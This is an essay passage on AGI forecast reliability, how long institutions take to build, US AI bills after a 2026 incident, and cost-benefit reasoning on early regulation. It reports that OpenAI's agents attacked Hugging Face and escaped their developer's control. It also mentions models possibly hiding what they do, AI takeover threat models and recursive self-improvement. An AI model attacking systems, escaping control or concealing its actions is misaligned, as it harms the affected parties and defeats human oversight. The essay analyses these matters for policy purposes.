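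Ord notes in an essay for Forethought that since 2023 Kokotajlo has come to expect AGI later and Erdil earlier. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, may since have moved its forecast back to an earlier date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update from November 2026 which, according to its title, expects the "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all. Forecasts that move by years within months are a poor basis for fixing the date of a law. The probability of AGI within ten years is steadier than the expected date, because Kokotajlo's probability was high before and after each revision.

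Sarma and colleagues observe that no AGI forecast has yet been resolved in a way that lets anyone measure forecasters' accuracy. Some soon will be. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, he will have been wrong about what was most likely, but that outcome would be consistent with the 2023 survey's estimate of a 10 percent chance by 2027.

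Forecasters build a track record faster on questions that resolve sooner. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI results for the end of 2025, including the best score on a test of AI research. Someone who does well on such questions for a few years has earned some trust about the next few years, but it's much less clear that they have earned any about 2045.

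### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count the accidents that similar drivers have had, and an astronomer can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. Without past cases or a tested theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement. Nobody has watched other civilisations build superintelligent AI or tested a theory of how it would cause extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that all estimates of this risk are personal judgements.

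Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the chance of very rare events. If she gives a 1 percent chance to events that happen one time in a thousand, it would take hundreds of such forecasts to show that she was wrong. They also object on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an intuition with a number attached is not such a reason.

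Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies only partly to the date of AGI. They acknowledge that forecasts of AI milestones are more useful than forecasts of extinction, because milestones are common enough for forecasters to build up a record. A 10 or 25 percent chance of early AGI is also far from the tiny probabilities that are hardest to test. But AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters have no earlier arrivals to count, and they have no tested theory of how much computation or how many new ideas it needs. Sarma and colleagues see predictive value in trends in computing power, investment and the returns to larger models. Forecasters can use these trends to estimate how large the models of 2029 are likely to be, but not whether a model of that size would be AGI.

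Defenders of the reply can answer that waiting also relies on a probability. Suppose the harm that early rules would prevent is 100 times the harm they would do. By the opening section's calculation, a legislator who weighs the two and decides to wait must think the chance that delay leaves people unprotected is below 1 percent. She needs evidence for that number as much as her opponent needs evidence for 10 percent, even if she has never stated it or thought about it. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that policy decisions are implicitly "big bets on guesses about the future". Grace would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever happens to be in charge, though she sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable.

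People who dismiss every forecast can't consistently argue as though AGI were decades away, because if the probability of early AGI is unknowable, they can't know that it is low. LeCun's claim that human-level AI is distant is itself a forecast, and a personal judgement of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

But the answer only removes an unfair advantage from one side. It doesn't show that the chance of early AGI is 10 percent rather than 1, so it can't support a measure that needs the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor can also still object on grounds of legitimacy that a government that bans a model is coercing someone on the basis of a guess, while a government that waits is not. That distinction is reasonable. It is a strong objection to limits on training, but a very weak one to hiring engineers to test models, which involves no coercion beyond taxation. Some reasons for waiting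 also don't depend on the probability of early AGI, such as the worry that a rule written now wouldn't fit the system that arrives.

For most measures, a legislator may need to know only whether the chance of early AGI is high enough to justify the measure. The rough figures for the next ten years run from 4 percent, for a narrow curve around the institute's median, to Kokotajlo's 76 percent. If a measure is justified even at 4 percent, the forecasters' disagreement doesn't matter. If it is justified only above 50 percent, she would have to side with Kokotajlo or the users of Metaculus against most of the surveyed experts. If the threshold is between 4 and 50 percent, the unreliability of the forecasts is a real problem. None of the figures includes the chance that early AGI would do harm, which she has to estimate separately.

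Sarma and colleagues prefer to avoid the argument over probabilities. They compare AGI with a war over Taiwan, which American planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. Their test is whether a scenario is plausible, serious and one nobody is ready for, and early AGI meets all three conditions. The test is a sensible way to decide what deserves a plan, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend. Planners can imagine far more plausible disasters than any government could afford to prepare for, and they need probabilities to choose between them.

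They also point out that a 20 percent chance of some event doesn't show whether a given policy would change it, and they recommend asking forecasters conditional questions instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that did something similar. Participants estimated how likely it was that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent for experts on AI forecasting and 8 percent for superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. People who can't agree on a date may therefore agree fairly closely on which event should alarm them, and a government could check for that event.

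## How long institutions take, and whether a warning would come in time

Governments have built some new institutions in little more than a year, but others take much longer. Bengio wrote that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place. A legislator who wants to wait for a warning needs to know how long the institution she might have to build would take.

The times in the table run from when a government or international body first set out to act until the institution could do at least part of its job.

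| Institution or safeguard | Start | Working | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, duties on high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 (planned) | 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | May 1981 | July 1989 | 8 years 2 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
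| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961 | March 1970 | 8 years 3 months |
| Protecting model weights from the most capable states | May 2024 (not yet possible) | 2028 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years or more |
| California's frontier transparency law | February 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| US Atomic Energy Act | October 1945 | January 1947 | 1 year 3 months |
| US federal airport screening | September 2001 | November 2002 | 1 year 2 months |
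| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | May 2024 | 1 year 1 month |

These figures depend on the starting points chosen. Scientists first warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases might destroy the ozone layer, and counting from then, the Montreal Protocol took 15 years rather than eight. The cases are also well-known ones, not a random sample, so they give a range but not a reliable average.

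### The slow cases

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due in August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and legislators postponed the rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

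The original proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the European Parliament voted for its version in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Enforceable frontier rules took a little over three years from that vote, compared with five from the original proposal. The EU could add those rules so quickly only because it was already negotiating a law. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT before proposing anything, it would have started about a year and a half later.

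Treaties tend to be slower because several governments have to agree. United Nations members began work on an ozone treaty in 1981 and signed a general convention in March 1985, but it set no limits on ozone-depleting gases. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after that report, and its first limits took effect in July 1989. The report probably sped up the agreement, but countries had already been negotiating for four years when it appeared.

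Nuclear weapons are a less hopeful example. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 was a warning nobody could have missed. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy the next year, but the Soviet Union rejected its terms. President Eisenhower suggested an international agency in 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force only in 1970, after 25 years in which governments agreed that the weapons were dangerous but not on what each of them should give up. By then, five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

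Engineering delays some safeguards more than politics does. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that no company could yet protect its weights from the most determined operations of the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In February 2026 Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within two more years without something like a pause. Together these judgements imply a minimum lead time of nearly four years. However, no government has yet committed to the project, so a serious effort might go faster.

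David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research funder ARIA, is also doubtful about the science of making AI reliable. According to LiFO's *Ερευνητής προειδοποιεί ότι ο κόσμος ίσως να μην προλάβει να προετοιμαστεί*, a Greek report of an interview from January 2026, he thinks economic pressure makes it unlikely that this science will mature in time. He thinks it is more realistic to control and limit the damage. A legislature can fund the research, but it can't shorten the time the research takes just by voting sooner.

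### What made the fast ones fast

Three of the institutions in the table took between 13 and 15 months. Britain's prime minister announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, with £100 million to spend. Seven months later it became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and by May 2024 it had published test results for five models. The government could move this quickly because it put the taskforce inside an existing department and needed no act of Parliament. But without an act, the institute had no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release, so it relied on companies to give it access.

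The American Atomic Energy Act was a strong law. Congress received the first bill two months after Hiroshima, President Truman signed a different one in August 1946, and a new commission took control the following January. The government already owned the laboratories, factories and uranium, which the commission inherited from the wartime Manhattan Project, and there was no private nuclear industry to object. Congress settled who would control the technology in the United States but could not control it abroad, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. In 1954 Congress had to rewrite the act so that private companies could build reactors.

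After the attacks of September 2001, Congress took ten weeks to pass a law putting the federal government in charge of airport screening. A year later, federal employees were checking passengers at more than 400 airports. The airports already had checkpoints and equipment, and the government could hire many of the people who worked there. Cargo received less attention, and airlines did not have to screen all the cargo they loaded onto passenger planes in the United States until August 2010.

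The speed of the response to September 11 is not reassuring, because it came only after nearly 3,000 people had died. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a counterterrorism veteran writes that the signs of danger are often visible, but that nobody combines them into a case strong enough to prompt action.

A warning can lead governments to act without killing anybody, though. After the Second World War, American officials asked for an initial budget of $33.5 million for a National Science Foundation, but it received $3.5 million in its first full year, according to *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. NASA opened within a year, largely because Congress could convert an older aeronautics agency. The GW Regulatory Studies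 Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* gives a smaller example from the 1980s, when a computer worm not meant to do damage led the American government to create the first Computer Emergency Response Team.

In most of these cases, one government acted alone and took over existing staff or equipment. AI companies own today's AI laboratories, so Congress can't simply transfer them to a commission, as it did with the government's atomic laboratories in 1946. But it could expand a testing agency quickly if it had already set up a small one.

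Even a light AI rule can take a single state nearly two years when no disaster prompts it. In California, a state senator introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a lighter successor, SB 53, which mainly requires transparency from a handful of companies. It took effect in January 2026.

### What a delay costs

The wide forecast from the previous section, with a median of 20 years and an 80 percent interval from 5 to 80 years, can show how much lead time matters. Suppose a treaty or detailed regulatory code takes seven years and a transparency law takes two. The table gives the probability that AGI arrives before the rule is ready. The last column assumes that legislators always get a signal they accept exactly three years before AGI and start work at once.

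| Lead time | Start today | Start in five years | Wait for the three-year warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven years | 17% | 32% | 100% |
| Two years | 2% | 17% | 2% |

If legislators start today on a rule that takes seven years to complete, the forecast gives a 17 percent chance that AGI will have arrived by the time the rule is ready. If they start in five years, the rule will be ready in year 12, and the chance rises to 32 percent. For a rule that takes two years, the chance is 2 percent if they start today and 17 percent if they start in five years.

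A five-year delay therefore lowers the chance that the rule is in force before AGI arrives by about 15 percentage points with either lead time. The delay removes five years of protection in both cases, and this forecast happens to give about the same probability to years 2 to 7 as to years 7 to 12. People who cite slow institutions often imply that delay is more harmful when a rule takes longer, but that isn't the case under this forecast. If the forecast were more concentrated in the near future, delaying the faster rule would do more harm.

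Lead time matters much more if legislators plan to wait for a warning. If the warning comes three years before AGI, a rule with a seven-year lead time will be ready four years too late. A rule with a two-year lead time will be ready a year early, unless AGI is already less than two years away. With a two-year lead time, waiting therefore does no worse than starting today, and it lets legislators write the rule with better information.

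That result depends on the signal being reliable. If half the time no accepted signal comes, and the legislator never starts without one, even the two-year rule is too late about 51 percent of the time. Someone who prefers to wait could reduce this risk by setting a date to start even if no signal has appeared.

If the rule takes seven years, it will also come too late in the 17 percent of cases in which AGI arrives sooner, even if legislators start today. It would probably be too late on Kokotajlo's forecast, which gives a 63 percent chance of AGI by January 2033. People who expect AGI by 2030 would therefore do better to rely on existing laws, emergency powers, or an agreement among the few leading companies.

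The numbers also support building capacity first. If Congress sets up the agency, hires its staff and settles the technical definitions in advance, it might cut the lead time from seven years to two, and a three-year warning would then be long enough. An if-then law could cut the remaining delay to the time companies need to comply. But in both cases Congress has to do the slow work before the warning comes.

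### What the warnings of 2026 produced

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. Some people who had thought such dangers were distant changed their minds. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, a journalist recalls that writing about AI as a threat to humanity's survival had seemed premature at best in May, but that she was writing about it by August.

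Legislators also reacted faster than usual, according to Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل يكون «الرجل الذي بقي» مفتاح إنقاذ العالم؟*. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their models. The article says companies that ignored an emergency order to slow down or stop could face fines of up to $20 million a day. It adds that being able to switch off a system doesn't mean knowing when to do it, especially if models get better at hiding what they are doing.

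The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced in the House the same day. Of these bills, it is the most important test of how Congress responds. Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had released that draft on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported at the time. That was more than five weeks before the attack, so the bill did not originate as a reaction to it.

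The June draft already covered many of the relevant risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk included harmful action by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, if that action could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Large developers would have to publish safety plans and pay for an outside audit every six months. They would also have to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

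So the attack didn't prompt the bill, but because it had been drafted earlier, Congress had a detailed text to consider within days. In The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center says that the act draws on California and New York laws, and finds it ironic that it would also restrict what those states can do.

The main obstacle has been disagreement over whether federal law should override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add a similar measure to a defence bill also failed. The June draft proposed a narrower override lasting three years. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI replied that the draft "cannot serve as the basis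 for productive dialogue". After the attack, Obernolte and Trahan reduced the override but did not remove it. Even if a warning persuades nearly everyone in Congress that AI is dangerous, they may still disagree about who should regulate it.

Procedure caused further delay. As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was waiting in a different committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces might be ready for a vote in December.

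By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require more incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. These additions could be a response to the year's events, but they came more than four months after the attack.

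The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of public feeling about AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined two issues, and many people mainly object to data centres near their homes, so the result isn't clear support for frontier regulation. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

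Trump has been harder to persuade than Congress. In June his administration asked companies for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But in mid-September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). On 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack, he and six companies signed the White House accord. It was the quickest agreement between the American government and the companies, and nobody can enforce it in court.

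Other legislators went further. In September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development. In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs an organisation that campaigns for such bans, calls Sobel's bill the world's first. These bills show that some politicians are alarmed, but any legislator can introduce one, so they are weak evidence of how soon a law might pass.

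None of this proves that Congress can't respond to a warning. Congress took a year to pass the Atomic Energy Act after Hiroshima, and the attack on Hugging Face was a far weaker warning than Hiroshima or September 11. By the start of December, less than five months had passed since the attack, and an election had taken up much of that time.

The FRONTIER Act would also take time to put into effect after it passed. The June draft relied on private auditors, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would first have to license them. Congress has never formally authorised that office, though the draft would do so and give it $100 million a year. If Congress passed the act at the end of 2027 and the first audits began a year later, they would come almost two and a half years after the attack. That would be soon enough if dangerous systems arrive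 in 2035, but too late if they arrive in 2028.

One part of the bill could work much sooner. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Once Congress had granted this power, the Secretary could use it without waiting for auditors, but would still need somebody able to recognise the risk. That is a reason to build up the office's technical staff now.

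### Whether a clearer warning would come in time

Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that people will settle their disagreements about AI before it is too late to change course. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says that our actions over the next two to ten years will decide whether humanity survives. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He doesn't claim that the number is precise, but uses it to express how many basic questions about AI's future and safety remain open. He thinks governments should pause development now rather than wait for the answers.

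Narayanan and Kapoor give more reason for patience. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and if they are right, governments will see most of its effects developing and have time to adjust. Even if AI spread three times as fast as electricity did in American factories, a government that needed seven years to act might still keep up.

How well this answers Irving depends on which harm comes first. Companies have to adopt AI before it causes job losses, so slow adoption gives a long warning of them. But the attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on customers adopting AI, and a state that stole a model's weights could use the model before hospitals and banks did. So slow adoption gives little warning of dangers that arise inside a laboratory, including the takeover that Irving fears most.

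Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack was a warning. Agents escaped their developer's control but seem to have injured nobody, and companies and governments can now prepare for a worse case. Irving's argument would be weak if AI reliably failed in small ways before it failed catastrophically and people drew the right lesson each time.

The response to the attack gives some reason to doubt the second condition, because experts who agree on most of what happened disagree about what it means. LeCun saw a preventable engineering failure. Paul Christiano used to lead AI safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he sees almost the same sequence of events that an attempted AI takeover would follow. He thinks it mainly lacked any ambition to take over completely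 and any view of humans as obstacles.

More incidents might not resolve the disagreement. *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Someone who thinks the July attack was an engineering failure can think the same about each of these cases.

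Irving's argument also has a gap, because legislators can act on a warning without settling the questions that divide LeCun and Christiano. Both men's accounts support requiring better containment during tests. Similarly, Congress created NASA after Sputnik without knowing how the Cold War would end. So persistent deep disagreement is a strong reason not to wait for consensus before considering a pause, but a much weaker reason to doubt that Congress would pass a containment rule after an accident.

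The length of the warning may also shrink. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a danger that would have taken five years to develop might take one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this process could keep accelerating by itself, without more researchers or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI then helps to find better algorithms. Existing algorithms also affect how hard it is to find new ones. Progress accelerates by itself when

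ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and C is the capability of AI. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 percent. If the first term were 0.5, the loop through AI would have to contribute more than 0.5 for the total to exceed 1. If the total stays below 1, AI still contributes to AI research, but progress slows unless people add more researchers or computers.

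To apply this to current systems, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that the condition holds if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the gain at roughly 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising. So AI research is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but they don't rule out that it soon will.

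A government could get early warning by tracking whether the gap between 9 and 15 percent is narrowing. But the estimate is crude, and the companies hold the best evidence. The paper recommends that they publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A law requiring these figures would cost little and might give governments more warning. Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee dangerous AI, because systems might get much better at a narrow kind of AI research but little else, or run short of computing power or data.

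Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, and thinks AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If he is right, the warning time is already shorter than every lead time in the first table except possibly the three shortest. He therefore thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to stop later, when stopping matters most. As with the seven-year rule, the argument is that people have to build the means to stop before they know they need it. But his argument requires a restriction now, which someone who gives early AGI only a small chance may not accept.

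A disaster might remove the disagreement, but it might also come too late or fail to bring governments together. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, discusses a paper from the think tank Chatham House arguing that only a major crisis will lead to global coordination on AI. He thinks even that is too optimistic. The nuclear case supports his view, since a non-proliferation treaty came only a quarter of a century after Hiroshima.

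Stopping development may not need a treaty at first, because so few organisations can build the most advanced systems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that probably fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed, though he thinks getting them to agree would be hard. They could make such an agreement in days, but each would then want proof that the others were keeping to it, and training inspectors to provide that proof would take much longer.

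## Weighing the cost of acting too early against acting too late

A legislator who knew exactly how long a rule would take and how much warning she would get would still have to decide whether the rule's protection outweighed its drawbacks. Winter and Bullock call this a dilemma. A government that acts too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, and one that acts too late may no longer be able to govern the technology in any meaningful way.

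| | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Government acts early | A rule is in force, and prevents some of the harm if it fits the system that arrives | People pay for the rule for years before they need it, and it may be out of date by then |
| Government acts late | No rule is in force, unless a warning left enough time | The government has avoided years of costs and can write a better rule |

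Legislators can choose when to regulate but not when AGI arrives. People who call regulation premature usually worry about acting early when AGI comes late, while those who reply that AGI might come early worry about acting late if it does. Both outcomes are bad, so pointing to one of them doesn't settle when to regulate.

Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of a common argument that acting too late does more harm than acting too early. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, the results could include safety failures in high-stakes uses, chaotic regulation and falling behind countries with more coherent strategies. If it arrived in 2050, governments that had started preparing in the 2020s would apparently have lost little. They would have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, which would have been useful anyway. But money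 spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems, and a badly written rule might stop people from using today's AI tools to defend themselves.

People who argue that acting early has small downsides assume that governments will build capacity, while those who argue that the downsides are large mostly assume that governments will restrict companies. Acting too late may therefore be a much worse mistake than acting too early when the policy is a testing agency, but not when it is a pause in training.

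### Harms and costs that nobody can undo

People often give uncertainty as a reason to wait. Whether it is one depends on which mistakes they could correct later.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. A government that preserves a valley can still flood it later, but flooding can't be undone. Preserving the valley is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, because people may learn something in the meantime that changes their minds. This extra value is called quasi-option value. *Metis AI* (2026) explains that someone who ignores this value and treats the choice as a one-off calculation will tend to commit too early.

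In AI, this reasoning favours restraint by developers, since nobody can recall a dangerous open model once thousands of people have copied it. But regulation has irreversible costs too, because companies can't get back what they spent complying with a rule that the government later abandons. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, reviews the research on irreversible business investments. A firm that can't recover an investment should generally demand more than a positive expected return before it commits, because it could wait and learn more. In a 2000 paper on environmental policy, the economist Robert Pindyck considered both the unrecoverable costs of a regulation, which favour waiting, and the permanent damage it would prevent, which favours acting.

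Suppose a licensing system costs 10 to set up and is equally likely to prove worth 30 or nothing. Setting it up now has an expected net value of 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5. If the government could find out by waiting a year whether the system works, it could pay for the system only if it did. Waiting would then have an expected net value of 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10, so it would be better to wait even though acting now is worth more than it costs.

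Now suppose AGI arrives during that year with probability p, making the system useless if the government has waited. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) × 10, and acting now is better only if p is above 50 percent. But if a working system is worth 300, acting now is worth 140 and waiting is worth (1 − p) × 145, so acting now is better if p is above about 3.4 percent. Waiting avoids an expected waste of 5 in both cases, but the loss if AGI arrives first is much larger when a working system is worth more.

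The example also assumes that a government can wait and still act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that not every postponed decision is a real option. To have one, the decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what she can lose meanwhile, and a meaningful choice at the end. A legislature that waits for AGI to come closer may have none of these. The paper also distinguishes waiting from running a pilot, in which a firm pays to learn something it wouldn't learn by waiting. A government's nearest equivalent to a pilot is a small agency that tests models.

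In deciding when to act, how fast people learn matters as much as what they might lose. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise on whether to cut emissions now or wait for better evidence of how strongly the climate responds. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate might soon pass a tipping point. Ord and LeCun disagree about AI in much the same way. Ord doubts that the uncertainty will be resolved in time, while LeCun expects gradual progress that people can watch.

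### When early action pays

The opening section compared the burden of having rules five years early with the harm that working rules would have prevented. How much harm they would have prevented depends on how dangerous AGI would be and how well the rules would work, so it helps to consider these two factors separately.

Let d be the probability that AGI arrives after the early rule would have been ready but before the delayed one is, and q the chance that a warning would still have allowed the government to act in time. The probability that delay leaves people unprotected is then d(1 − q). Unprepared arrival ends in disaster with probability h, the rule would have removed a share e of that danger, and the disaster would do harm H. If C is the cost of having the rule five years earlier, early action pays when

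d(1 − q)heH > C

The wide forecast in the previous section gives a d of about 0.15. Suppose no useful warning comes, so q = 0. Let h be 0.05, which matches the median estimate of extinction or something similarly bad in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and let the rule remove a fifth of the danger, so e = 0.2. The left side is 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.2 × H, or 0.0015H. Early action is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.15 percent of the harm.

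If the disaster would kill a million people and each death is valued at $10 million, a little below the figures American agencies use, H is $10 trillion and the rule is worth up to $15 billion over the five years. The draft bill in Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, or $500 million over the same period. On these assumptions, starting that funding five years early would pay for itself if it removed at least about 0.7 percent of the danger. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formula. They think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do much more harm than building testing facilities too soon.

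The next table shows the highest cost at which early action is worthwhile, as a percentage of H, with d held at 0.15 and h at 0.05.

| Share of the danger the rule removes (e) | No useful warning (q = 0) | Useful warning half the time (q = 0.5) | Useful warning nine times in ten (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.038% | 0.019% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 0.150% | 0.075% | 0.015% |
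| 50% | 0.375% | 0.188% | 0.038% |

A rule that removes none of the danger isn't worth any burden, even if AGI is certain to arrive early. Doubling the share of the danger that a rule removes adds as much to its value as doubling the chance of early AGI. Someone who defends a bill by citing short timelines therefore also has to explain why it would work. Some rules may even increase the danger, for example if a strict law drove development to countries that take less care.

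People disagree far more about the probability of disaster than about the probability of early AGI. The two forecasters in the opening section gave probabilities of AGI within ten years that differed by a factor of 25. Irving thinks there is a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, while Ng's illustration puts the chance of extinction through an AI takeover at less than one in ten million, a difference of more than five million times. If Irving is right about the danger, even a small chance of early AGI justifies a great deal of regulation, but if Ng is right, early rules against a takeover would hardly be worth having even if AGI arrived next year.

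C must include more than compliance costs, because an early rule may stop legislators from passing a better one later. Suppose a rule takes seven years to build. The previous section's forecast gives a 68 percent chance that AGI arrives more than twelve years from now, by which time a delayed rule would also be ready. If the early rule removes 20 percent of the danger but permanently blocks a later rule that would remove 25 percent, the loss is 0.68 × 0.05 × h × H, or 0.034hH. The protection the early rule gives before the delayed rule would be ready is worth only 0.15 × 0.2 × h × H, or 0.030hH, so the early rule is a mistake even if compliance costs nothing.

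Few laws block improvements forever, so this is an extreme case. But it shows that Ball has good reason to worry about early rules shaping later ones, and that a rule's supporters should care a lot about how easily legislators can replace it. If legislators can replace an early rule freely, the loss disappears and the rule still protects people in the meantime.

### The lives that delay might cost

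Restrictions might also cause deaths by delaying useful AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure.

His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 with it if all went well. Launching it immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

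(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent.

Bostrom's argument matters here because a short delay could outweigh a good deal of protection. If the harm is the death of all eight billion people alive, 0.15 percent of it is 12 million deaths, about as many as now occur in ten weeks. A rule with that value would therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented if it delayed a successful superintelligence by more than ten weeks. The comparison is crude because it assumes superintelligence would prevent almost every death as soon as it arrived. It is also a weak argument against a duty to report incidents, which might not delay anything.

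The result also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people who exist now and leaves future generations for later work. Counting them would add far more to the harm of extinction than to the harm of a few years' delay. Even among people alive now, the old and the sick have more to gain from moving quickly than the young and healthy.

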